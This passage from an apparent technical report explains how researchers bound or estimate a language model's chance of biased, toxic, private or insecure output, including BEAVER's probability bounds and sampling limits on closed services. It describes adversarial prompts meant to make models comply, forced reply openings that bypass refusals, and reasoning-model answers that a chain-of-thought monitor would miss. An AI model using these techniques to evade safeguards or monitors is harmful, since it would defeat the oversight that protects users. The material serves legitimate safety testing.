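A later comparison using a different test gave a similar result. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) turned BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, into story openings for models to continue in English and Korean. The story results were inconsistent with the multiple-choice results.

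### What a fixed pattern is good for

Templates are still useful. Seshadri and colleagues call them a convenient and helpful diagnostic tool, and *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes them as useful probes for specific kinds of bias, though it favours open-ended questions for studying realistic use. A large gap after "The woman was trained in" establishes that the model has the association under that wording and gives the tester a reason to look for it elsewhere. The association may still exist even if the gap is small.

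Exact probabilities are also more precise than samples of generated text. Lum and colleagues generated 30 texts per task and occupation with the Llama models. With so few texts, a neutral model would get a neutrality score of about 0.15 by chance, because the measure counts every random deviation from an even split as bias. A query that scores the strings directly has no sampling error and returns the same number every time.

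Repeatability is most valuable for comparing versions of one model. A developer can run the same query before and after further training, and any change in the exact probabilities comes from the model. Whether the change is an improvement depends on the wording, so a single template isn't enough. A regular expression can hold the variants in the prefix:

`The ((man)|(woman)) ((was)|(had been)) ((trained)|(educated)) in`

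This gives four wordings for each gender, or 80 strings across both genders and all ten fields. The tester can compute D for each wording and report the range as well as the average. If a new version has a lower D under all four wordings, that is much better evidence than a drop under one. Keeping a few wordings unpublished guards against a model that has been tuned to the public ones.

Readers can also see from the pattern exactly which genders, fields and phrases the tester chose. Someone who objects to the choice of fields can add nursing, for example, and run the query again. This is harder with stories that a researcher has already collected and classified.

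A query can also start from a realistic text. In their talk, Kuchnik and colleagues used an email to a coworker about a software bug, which breaks off after the word "What". One of GPT-2 XL's completions was a profane version of "What is wrong with you?", and it was five times as likely when the email was addressed to Brittney instead of Michael. The completion is plainly unwelcome, and the ratio is an effect size that needs no p-value. But a comparison of two names can't separate gender from whatever else the names suggest, so a proper test would use many names of each gender and report how much the ratio varies among them.

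## Bounding the chance of toxic, private or insecure output

A profane email is unwelcome whoever receives it, so the tester needs to know the probability of such output, not how it differs between groups. Often the tester also needs proof that this probability stays below some limit. ReLM's search for insults shows only what the model can write. A later system, BEAVER, computes guaranteed bounds on how often a response breaks a rule.

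### The search for six insults

Kuchnik and colleagues searched one file of the Pile, a large public collection of training text, for six words that people use almost only as personal insults. An ordinary text search found 2,807 matches in seconds. In the prompted test, they gave GPT-2 XL a sentence up to the insult and checked whether the model could supply the rest with k = 40. In the unprompted test, the model had to produce the whole sentence.

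The baseline query accepted only the exact text in its canonical tokenization. The wider query accepted every tokenization and any text within one character of the original. It processed more than 150 prompts in five hours.

| Prompted test | Prompts with a match |
|---|---|
| Wider query | 91% |
| Baseline, same prompts | 27% |
| Baseline, full set of prompts | 37% |

The paper reports a 2.5-fold gain, which is 91% divided by 37%, but those two figures come from different sets of prompts. On the same prompts, the gain is 3.4-fold (91/27).

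Part of the gain comes from the fact that allowing edits makes the query easier to match. One match was "She's a witch", where "witch" is one letter away from one of the six insults. Kuchnik and colleagues describe such false positives as occasional. The edits also catch real insults that an exact search would miss, such as those spelled phonetically or with an asterisk, so someone has to read the matches to know how many are real insults.

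The unprompted test produced 6,616 matches, or 2.4 per sentence, which the paper reports as 93 times the baseline. But only 8% of the sentences could be extracted, and two of them produced more than 900 matches each, together over a quarter of the total. Different tokenizations of the same text also count as separate matches. Long sentences have more chances to match, because a 100-character sentence has about 19,000 one-character variants if the edits can use any of the 95 printable keyboard characters. The 93-fold gain therefore reflects the number of variants the query allows more than GPT-2 XL's tendency to produce insults.

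Both tests measure only reachability, and the prompts came from sentences in which a person had gone on to write an insult. The 91% therefore does not measure how often GPT-2 XL would insult its users.

### What a word list misses and what it wrongly catches

Kuchnik and colleagues limited their test to explicit toxicity, which suits a regular expression. But a writer can demean a group without using any explicitly toxic word. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) cover such text in *ToxiGen*, a dataset of 274,000 generated statements, both toxic and harmless, about 13 minority groups. They note that detectors often flag harmless text merely because it mentions such a group.

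*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) audited AutoMod, the moderation filter on the streaming platform Twitch, and found both kinds of error. The researchers sent test messages to private channels with the filter at its strictest setting. AutoMod uses machine learning, but it depended heavily on slurs. It caught 22% of hateful messages overall and 6.8% in two collections of implicit hate. When the researchers added slurs to messages that had got through, the filter removed all of them. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage.

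Quotation is a common source of false alarms. A person who rebuts a hateful claim often repeats it first, and a word list flags both the claim and the rebuttal. Trained classifiers also make this mistake. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested eight systems on hateful statements and on replies that challenge them. The toxicity score from Perspective, a widely used moderation service, wrongly flagged 20% of the replies and missed 37% of the hateful statements. GPT-4, the most accurate of the eight, wrongly flagged 9% and missed 20%.

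A better detector has to evaluate the whole response, and it usually can't be written as a pattern. The tester then needs a way to compute the probability of a property that only a program can check.

### From a pattern to an oracle

An oracle is a fixed program that reads a complete response and decides whether it has a given property. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a model's response to one prompt satisfies an oracle. It uses three oracles of increasing complexity.

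| Task | What counts as a violation | How the oracle checks |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | the response contains any of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus | string matching |
| Secure code | the completed C or C++ code matches a known insecure construction | 26 regular expressions and 38 queries about the code's syntax |
| Toxicity | the response, or any beginning of it, gets a toxicity score of at least 0.5 | Detoxify, a trained classifier |

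A regular expression could replace the first oracle exactly. It could also replace the third in principle, because responses have at most 32 tokens and the set of toxic ones is therefore finite, but nobody could write that expression down. BEAVER runs the oracle on responses as its search reaches them, so it doesn't need a description of the whole set. The oracle takes decoded text as input, so every tokenization of a response counts without a separate translation step.

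### How the bounds work

Suresh and colleagues explain the method with a toy model that writes shell commands. A user asks it to list the files in a directory, and the oracle rejects any command that deletes files (`rm`), changes permissions (`chmod`) or opens the password file. The model starts with `ls` (probability 0.60), `echo` (0.15), `rm` (0.12), `chmod` (0.05) or `cat` (0.05), or stops immediately (0.03).

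The software builds a tree of partial responses and always takes the most likely response it hasn't processed, as ReLM's shortest-path search does. If the response is incomplete, the software runs the model once and adds the possible next tokens to the tree. If it is complete, the oracle classifies it.

| Item taken | Probability | What happens | Shown safe | Shown violating | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
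| empty response | 1.00 | extended | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| `ls` | 0.60 | extended | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| `ls -la` | 0.36 | extended | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| `ls -la`, end | 0.30 | safe | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| `ls`, end | 0.18 | safe | 0.48 | 0 | 0.52 |
| `echo`, `rm`, `echo ~`, `rm -rf` | 0.15 to 0.10 | each extended | 0.48 | 0 | 0.52 |
| `echo ~`, end | 0.10 | safe | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 |
| `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | extended | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 |
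| `rm -rf /home`, end | 0.09 | violation | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

After eight forward passes, the probability of a safe command lies between 0.58 and 0.91. If S is the probability shown safe, V the probability shown violating and U the unresolved remainder, then

S ≤ P(safe) ≤ S + U = 1 − V

These bounds hold at every step because every possible response is either classified or in exactly one unresolved branch. The probabilities of a partial response's continuations add up to the probability of that partial response, so U includes the probability of every response the software hasn't classified. The lower bound counts all of U as violating the rule, and the upper bound counts all of it as safe. Extending a branch divides its probability among smaller branches without changing U, while classifying a response moves its probability out of U. The bounds therefore never move farther apart, and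 the tester can stop at any time.

The oracle can sometimes reject a command before it is complete. Once a command contains `rm`, nothing that follows can make it acceptable, so the software can reject that whole branch (probability 0.12) as soon as it appears. The same applies to `chmod` (probability 0.05). The upper bound then falls to 0.83 with three fewer forward passes. This shortcut is valid only if a violation is permanent. With a date pattern, for example, rejecting "2024" because it is incomplete would discard valid dates that begin with it. The first version of BEAVER required violations to be permanent, while the revised version accepts any deterministic oracle and uses the shortcut only where it is valid.

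For toxicity, Suresh and colleagues fail a response if any beginning of it scores 0.5, so later text cannot undo a violation. A response that repeats an insult and then condemns it can fail at the quotation, even if the finished text would pass.

The search stops when every unresolved item has a probability below a chosen tolerance, which was 0.08 in the example. Suresh and colleagues prove that taking the most likely item first reaches any tolerance in the fewest forward passes. But a small tolerance doesn't guarantee a small gap between the bounds. In the example, no unresolved item has a probability above 0.06, but their probabilities add up to 0.33. In real runs, the software also discards very unlikely tokens to save memory and counts their probability as unresolved, which keeps the bounds valid.

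### Results for five open models

The experiments tested five models, ranging from 4 to 70 billion parameters, on 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combined a request from a published benchmark with adversarial instructions meant to make the model comply. Responses were limited to 16 tokens for the privacy task and 32 for the others. A prompt counted as risky if the lower bound on the chance of a violation was above 10%, safe if the upper bound was below 10%, and open otherwise.

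| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Secure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

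The models differ clearly on toxicity but hardly at all on privacy. A good result on one task doesn't imply a good result on another. For example, Qwen3-4B had the fewest risky prompts for toxicity, but nearly as many as Gemma for code.

As with ReLM's web addresses, a correct output doesn't prove memorization. Each privacy prompt shows five names with their email addresses from one domain, then asks for a sixth person's address. If the domain forms addresses from people's names, the model may be able to infer it. Leaking an inferred address may matter just as much to that person as leaking a memorized one.

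BEAVER labelled 969 of the 1,500 toxicity cases risky, 7.6 times as many as a sampler with the same budget. For code, BEAVER labelled 592 cases risky and the sampler 485, a ratio of 1.2. For privacy, the counts were almost equal. The toxicity ratio varied by model, from 5 for Gemma to 23 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The sampler in this comparison adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct responses it draws, which most testers would not do. A repeated response adds nothing to the total, and if a model can give thousands of different toxic responses, nearly all of the probability remains unaccounted for. An ordinary confidence interval would do far better. On Gemma's toxicity prompts, BEAVER used 595 forward passes on average, enough to generate 18 full-length responses, and its bounds show that at least 68% of Gemma's responses were toxic on average. For a prompt with that rate, about 12 of 18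 samples would be toxic, and a 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 18 starts at 41%, well above the 10% limit. BEAVER's 7.6-fold advantage therefore applies only to the comparison with another method that gives certainty.

Certainty is still useful when a test covers 1,500 cases, since a method that errs 2.5% of the time could mislabel dozens of them. But BEAVER's bounds are exact only for the probabilities it receives. Repeated runs gave different labels to 3 to 6 of 300 prompts because the model-serving software returned slightly different probabilities each time. The choice of oracle matters more. In an earlier experiment with 318 toxicity prompts, raising Detoxify's cutoff from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201.

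### A safe prompt can still fail one time in ten

A prompt labeled "safe" can still have a violation rate of almost 10%. A service that answered a million requests under such prompts could produce nearly 100,000 violations without contradicting the label.

Many harmful outputs are much rarer than that. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models without adversarial instructions. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely token at each step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. A request that produces a harmful answer once in thousands of attempts would easily pass a 10% limit.

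At such low rates, the judge's mistakes matter. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of requests sampled 10,000 times would get at least one false alarm. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge is more reliable than this, at least on Olmo's answers, but a tester should read the flagged answers before reporting a rare-event rate.

BEAVER can use a stricter limit, but this takes far more computation when a model has many ways to phrase its answer. Suresh and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B on the code task with three tolerances.

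| Tolerance | Forward passes per prompt | Average gap between bounds | Open prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 143 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 99 |

Each step takes about five times as many passes and shrinks the gap by less than 40%. If that trend continued, reaching an average gap of 0.1% would take tens of millions of times as many passes as in the last row. Private output is much easier to bound because an email address leaves little room for variation, and 15 to 26 passes per prompt brought the average gap below 0.05 for every model.

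Testing a model with the decoding rule that a product uses can also narrow the bounds. The main experiments used the model's full distribution at temperature 1. With a temperature of 0.7, a top-k cutoff of 20 and a limit on unlikely tokens, the number of open code prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9, while safe prompts rose from 53 to 189 and risky ones barely changed, from 103 to 102. Sharper decoding leaves the search much less unlikely text to examine, but the result applies only to those settings.

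### Searching for rare harm

A tester who suspects a very rare violation may want to prove only that it can happen. If n sampled responses are all harmless, the lower end of the standard 95% confidence interval (the Clopper–Pearson interval) is zero, and the upper end is

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

If 12 sampled responses are all harmless, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of a harmful response runs from zero to 26%. Bringing the upper end below one in a million takes about 3.7 million responses, all harmless, and the lower end stays at zero however many harmless responses are sampled.

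In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) also build a tree of partial responses, but steer the search towards harm. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless answers to find a direction associated with harm. The search favours likely branches whose activity is close to this direction. They add the probability of each branch the oracle rejects to a running total. Because these branches don't overlap, the total is always a valid lower bound on the probability of harm, even if the direction predicts harm poorly. The method never adds up the probability of harmless responses, so it can't certify that a prompt is safe.

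With a budget of 1,000 tokens per setting, ordinary sampling found no harm, while most of the lower bounds were between 10⁻³⁴ and 10⁻⁶. The smallest bounds have little practical meaning on their own. At a billion requests a day, harm with a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ would occur about once in 90 years, although the true probability may be much higher than the bound. The decoding rule also has a large effect on the bound. For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 raised it from about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 4 × 10⁻⁷. In three of the experiments, the oracle was a list of three terms, so it would count a refusal that names one of them as harmful.

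Suresh and colleagues compared their own implementation of this method with BEAVER on 200 cases, using two models and 50 prompts each for code and toxicity. With the same budget, their implementation labelled 51 cases risky and none safe, while BEAVER labelled 92 risky and 43 safe. The comparison used the 10% limit, which favours a search that takes the most likely text first. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would usually leave a harmful response of probability 10⁻⁶ in the unresolved remainder, and a directed search is better suited to finding it.

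Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of harmful output but don't guarantee a bound on it. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample from the altered model, and weight the harmful responses to correct for the change. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the original model. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. At that probability, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful response 95% of the time. As with other estimates from weighted samples, the result can be far too low if the altered model seldom produces the kind of harmful response that the original would.

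### Answers that follow a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and a monitor may read the chain to judge the answer's safety. Suresh and colleagues tested whether this works on two reasoning models. They sampled 50 chains for each of ten toxicity prompts and ten code prompts, then used BEAVER to bound the chance of a violation in the answer after each chain. The bounds are certain for a given chain, but any claim about the model's chains in general is inferred from the sample.

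| Model | Risky answers after a chain that decides to refuse (toxicity) | Risky answers after a chain whose draft code passes the oracle (code) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 6 of 103 | 11 of 49 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 9 of 301 | 80 of 164 |

In the cases that Suresh and colleagues inspected, the draft passed because it stopped before the line that the benchmark labels insecure, and the answer then included that line. The models were therefore not planning safe code and then writing something else in these cases, although the code results look as if they often do. A monitor who read only the chain would still have missed the problem.

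The bounds work poorly for refusals. Only 1 of the 301 refusing chains from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking led to an answer that BEAVER could label safe. A model can phrase a refusal in many ways, each with a tiny probability, so most of the total probability stayed unresolved. The result also depends on the chain. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, nine of the ten code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others, so a test of one chain per prompt could have given either result.

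### From single prompts to a distribution of prompts

Each of these bounds applies to a single prompt, but a developer usually wants to know about the prompts that people will send. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording can change the probability of harm by orders of magnitude, so a figure for one wording is weak evidence about a deployed system. To cover more prompts, the tester can define a distribution of prompts, draw a random sample from it and run BEAVER on each prompt in the sample.

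If each draw is independent, the number of risky prompts follows a binomial distribution, and the Clopper–Pearson interval gives a range for the risky share of the whole prompt distribution. Qwen3-4B had 103 risky code prompts out of 300, which gives a 95% interval of 29% to 40%. Because open prompts count as not risky, the upper end limits only the share that BEAVER would label risky. To limit the true share, the tester has to assume that all 143 open prompts are risky too. That leaves only 54 prompts that were certainly safe and raises the upper end to 86%, so the evidence is consistent with any true share from 29% to 86%.

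The statement also applies only to the chosen distribution. For toxicity, Suresh and colleagues combined each of 50 requests with 100 adversarial contexts, built from ten templates with extra instructions inserted at random. These 5,000 prompts are the whole population. The interval accounts for testing only 300 of them, but it does not cover other requests or templates. The privacy prompts all used a single template.

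Adversarial prompts are a reasonable choice for a model with public weights, since anyone can run it under any instructions. They would be misleading for a service with ordinary users. Gemma's 281 risky prompts are 94% of the toxicity sample. If only one request in a hundred were adversarial and none of the others were risky, the share of risky requests would be 0.94% for the same model.

The risky share also doesn't measure how far each prompt exceeds the limit, so a prompt with an 11% chance of a violation counts as much as one with a 99% chance. To estimate how many responses will be harmful, the tester can instead average the bounds over the sample. For Gemma, this puts the average chance of a toxic response between 68% and 97% for the 300 prompts tested, before allowing for sampling error.

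The tester has to fix the distribution and draw the sample before running any prompts. Someone who keeps adding contexts until the model fails may find real weaknesses, but can't use the binomial interval to estimate how common they are.

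## Applying queries to chat models, reasoning models and closed services

Kuchnik and colleagues ran their queries on GPT-2, which continues whatever text it receives. Most people now use models that reply to messages, often after a stretch of reasoning, and many of these models run on services that keep the weights private. Queries can still work on these models, but testers have to decide where to put the prefix, how to handle the reasoning, and how much they can conclude from a service's limited output.

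### Where the prefix goes

Before a chat model runs, software arranges the conversation in a fixed layout called a chat template. Special tokens mark the start of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's message and the assistant's reply. *Mind the Gap* (2025) notes that these tokens differ from model to model. The tokens and the system prompt are both part of the prefix, so changing either can change every probability that follows.

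The phone-number query from the start of this report now has three possible forms.

| Position of "My phone number is" | What the query measures |
|---|---|
| in the user's message | how the model replies to someone who writes these words |
| at the start of the assistant's reply | how the model finishes a reply that begins this way |
| in plain text, with no chat template | how the model continues a document |

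In the first form, the model will probably ask what the user needs, so almost no replies will match the pattern. The last form is closest to ReLM's original test and can help search for memorized text, but it doesn't show what users of a chat product see.

Even with the right template, a model may be about to write something the pattern doesn't allow. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, asked models to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer a multiple-choice question correctly after seeing a short note. The pattern allowed only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90, but the prompt quoted the question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability that rounds to 1, while the five forecasts had a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹². When left to continue, the model wrote "A" and then "50".

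Rescaling the five forecasts to sum to one hid the problem because the result looked like an ordinary forecast. Its AUC across three Qwen3 models was only 0.49. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Deleting the quoted instruction stopped all three models from starting their answers with a letter.

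The chat template can also interfere with scoring. The templates for Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B omit the space before the reply, so the most likely next token was often a bare space, which a pattern that starts with a digit doesn't allow. With Phi-3, all five forecasts began with the same token, so a score based on the first token couldn't distinguish them. Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability of the options, the most likely token overall and the model's unrestricted reply before using such a score.

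A low total calls for caution, but the rescaled probabilities can still be informative. Guo and colleagues also examined lm-polygraph, a library that estimates a model's confidence from the probability of the word "True" after a question about whether an answer is correct. On trivia questions, "True" and "False" had a median combined probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ on each Qwen3 model. The library's score did slightly worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.47. Dividing the probability of "True" by the combined probability of both words raised the AUC to 0.86. The same rescaling had failed for the forecasts, so only a comparison with known outcomes can show whether rescaled probabilities are informative when the total is tiny.

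### First tokens and written answers

Multiple-choice tests often use only the first token of the reply. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that when an answer is a single token, its probability may be a good approximation of how often the model would give that answer if sent the same request many times. But the first token may belong to a preamble such as "Sure", or to a refusal.

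Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the option letter with the highest first-token probability differs from the option the model chooses in its written reply. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the two differed in as many as 66.2% of cases on opinion-survey questions. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they differed in 51.4% of cases, and the model's accuracy was 41.0% from its written answers but 34.9% from first tokens. For the 70-billion-parameter version, they differed in only 13.2% of cases on MMLU.

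Refusals explained part of the gap between first-token choices and written answers. The smallest Llama 2 model refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, so first-token scoring counted answers the model would never have written. An example in the prompt also distorted the scores. When the sample answer was "C", the largest model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

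Wang and colleagues also shuffled the options and found that written answers were more consistent than first-token answers for five of the six models. *Look at the Text* (2024) found written answers more robust to changes in the prompt, except where the two methods agreed. These models are old, and the disagreement between methods shrank with model size, so the percentages don't apply to current models. A tester can still check a model with little effort by generating a few hundred full replies and counting how often they contradict the first-token result.

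### Forcing the opening of a reply

A tester can avoid a preamble by writing the first words of the reply and letting the model continue. Guo and colleagues did this with "Out of 100 such readers, about". For all nine models tested, the median total probability of the five forecasts rose from below one half to above it. The AUC for the Qwen3 models rose from 0.49 to 0.62. The forecasts were still poor, with a slightly higher squared error than always predicting 50%.

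The resulting probability is conditional on an opening the model might never have chosen. To find out how often users would see a match, the tester has to include the probability of the opening:

P(match) ≥ P(opening) × P(match | opening)

Suppose a model gives harmful instructions 60% of the time after "Sure, here is how", but starts only one in a million replies that way (both figures are invented). Replies with this opening add only 6 × 10⁻⁷ to the probability of harm. The 60% matters only if users can force the opening, as anyone who runs an open model can.

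An improbable opening doesn't always lead to an unusual answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that, on grade-school mathematics problems, the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Forcing the less likely tokens hardly changed the model's accuracy. In the base model, before instruction tuning, accuracy fell from 70.0% with the most likely token to 55.3% with the twentieth. These results are for mathematics, and an opening such as "Sure" could have a much larger effect on a request that the model would normally refuse, because it skips the point where the refusal would have started.

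### Summing over reasoning texts

A reasoning model can reach the same answer by many routes. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, write the probability of an answer a to a question q as a sum over every reasoning text r that could come before it:

P(a | q) = Σ P(r | q) × P(a | r, q)

If the pattern requires the answer to start immediately, the query measures only P(a | q, no reasoning). If the model rarely answers without reasoning, this probability is weak evidence of how it normally behaves. For example, a model might correctly answer an arithmetic problem 30% of the time when it has to reply at once and 95% of the time when it can work through the steps.

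The sum has far too many terms to compute, but a tester can estimate it by sampling. The model writes n reasoning texts freely, and the tester then scores the answer after each one:

P(a | q) ≈ (1/n) × Σ P(a | rᵢ, q)

If the right answer has probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.02 after four reasoning texts, the estimate is their mean, 0.74. With 100 texts, the standard error is at most five percentage points. Each text should end where the model ends it, because cutting the reasoning short and inserting the marker for the final answer would be another forced opening.

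Scoring the answer is more precise than sampling one answer per reasoning text and counting matches, but the gain depends on how much the answer's probability varies between reasoning texts. If an unwanted answer has a probability of one in 100,000 after every reasoning text, scoring it after one text is enough to detect it, whereas ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 replies per match. If the answer appears 90% of the time after one text in 10,000 and never otherwise, a tester who samples 1,000 texts has a 90% chance of missing it. *BEAVER* used this two-stage design to test reasoning models, with guaranteed bounds in place of exact scores.

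To calculate an answer's share within the pattern, the tester should add up the probabilities across all the reasoning texts before dividing. Suppose that after one reasoning text "Canberra" has a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" zero, while after another they have 0.0001 and 0.0009. Averaging Canberra's share over the two texts gives 55%, but the correct share is 99.9%, because the second text almost never leads to a match.

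### What constraints do to reasoning

In theory, models should give worse answers when a pattern forbids reasoning. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) considers patterns that allow only a finite set of final answers. A model restricted to "yes" or "no" must compute the result in a single step, and its fixed number of layers limits what it can compute in that step. Under standard assumptions, no such model can decide for every network whether one point is reachable from another. If the pattern leaves room for intermediate steps, a suitable model can solve the problem. The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited size, so it doesn't predict how much scores on any particular test will fall.

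CRANE lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only between markers such as << and >>. The table shows accuracy on word problems whose answers are formulas.

| Model | Direct answer, free | Direct answer, constrained | Reasoning, free | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27% | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12% | 13% | 21% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 42% | 42% | 42% | 45% |
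| QwQ-32B | 37% | 38% | 43% | 46% |

On all nine models tested, constrained answers scored between one point lower and five points higher than free answers without reasoning. The constraint itself therefore did little harm, and most of the deficit came from the missing reasoning. Free reasoning also lost points to syntax errors. Only 82% of the formulas Qwen2.5-Math wrote freely were valid, compared with 94% under CRANE.

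Other experiments put the reasoning inside the required format, for instance in one field of a JSON object. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Llama 3 8B solved 48.9% of grade-school mathematics problems this way and 77.9% when it reasoned freely and then wrote the answer in JSON. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 84.2% and 86.9%. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that keeping to a schema can be a substantial part of the task for models with fewer than three billion parameters, so they may give a wrong answer in a valid format.

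Later work attributes most of this loss to the prompt. *The Format Tax* (2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. Accuracy was 61.5% for free-form answers, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when the software also enforced it. Enforcement raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but didn't improve accuracy.

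Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and prove that masking can't lower the probability of a correct answer if the prompt and the reasoning text stay the same and the pattern allows that answer. With Zₜ as the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t along the correct answer,

P(correct, masked) = P(correct, free) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is at most one, so the result is at least the free probability. In the experiments, restricting the answer to a plausible form, such as exactly four letters, gave the most consistent gains, up to 17.4%. Forcing the reasoning to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped too, but it lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

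The formula also shows why a masked score can be too high. Because the score can be a large share of a small total, it can far exceed the rate at which users of the unmasked model see the answer. The proof also treats a correct unconstrained answer as wrong if it isn't in the expected format. It supports using constraints to get usable answers, but not to measure what the model does without them.

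### What closed services return

A tester who runs an open model can score any string after any prefix, but commercial services return much less. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, token probabilities are available only when reasoning is switched off. Reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so as of November 2026 neither model returns them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, so a tester can get probabilities from them, but only in a mode that may behave differently from the one people use.

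Where probabilities are available, OpenAI returns at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. If the model writes a token outside the top 20, the service returns a placeholder log-probability of −9999.0. A program that adds this placeholder to the other log-probabilities will treat an unlikely string as impossible. LangChain, a third-party programming library, documents a similar range of 1 to 20 candidates per step for Google's models.

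A list of the 20 most likely tokens is enough for some single-token questions. If the listed probabilities add up to 0.998, and those listed for the letters A to D add up to 0.95, the true total for the four letters lies between 0.95 and 0.952. But the list can't show whether an unlisted token ranks among the top 40, the cutoff in ReLM's memorization test. The service also provides these lists only for positions in the reply that the model wrote. Searching other branches would require the service to let the tester choose a partial reply for the model to continue.

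The two-stage estimate for reasoning models isn't available either. OpenAI's main programming interface provides reasoning tokens only in encrypted form, according to its reference page, *Create a model response*. The tester therefore can't read a reasoning text and score different answers after it.

Support for patterns is also partial. OpenAI accepts a JSON schema for ordinary replies, and a regular expression or grammar for the input a model writes to a custom tool (a program the developer connects to the model). A tester could collect dates by defining a tool whose input must be a date, but masking the disallowed tokens would distort how often each date appears. Correcting this distortion requires the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step, and OpenAI's reference lists probabilities only for messages and refusals, not for tool input.

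Documented options may also fail when used together. In a January 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reported that GPT-5.1 returned an empty list of probabilities when a JSON schema was set, while GPT-4.1 still returned them. This is one report about older models, but it is a good reason to try a small request before planning a test that needs both features.

### What repeated sampling can show

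A tester who can't get probabilities can still send the same prompt many times and check each reply against the pattern. The fraction of replies that match estimates the total probability of a match, and the count of each distinct match estimates its share of that total, without distortion from masking. A reasoning model produces separate hidden reasoning text for each reply, so sampling replies also averages over the reasoning texts.

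When nothing matches, the result is an upper limit. If the true probability of a match is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 replies without a phone number, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 1,000. The Clopper–Pearson interval used earlier for harmless responses gives a slightly higher limit, about 3.7/n, because it is two-sided and allows only a 2.5% chance of error in this direction.

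To rule out a string with a probability above one in a million, a tester needs about three million replies with no match. OpenAI's Chat Completions interface returns up to 128 replies per request, so this takes roughly 23,400 requests, and the tester pays for every token. Sampling also can't rank strings that never appear. A phone number with a probability of 10⁻⁷ and one with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would probably both produce zero matches in a sample of this size.

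The 3/n rule assumes that every reply is complete and comes from the same system. OpenAI's limit on output length includes reasoning tokens, so long reasoning can use up the limit before the answer begins. A program that checks only the text will record such a reply as a non-match. The tester should check the stated reason for stopping, then raise the limit or report truncated replies separately. Content filters can also remove text before it reaches the tester, so the rate then describes the filtered service, not the model alone. The provider may change the system during a long test, so the tester should record the dates and any version identifier returned with the replies.
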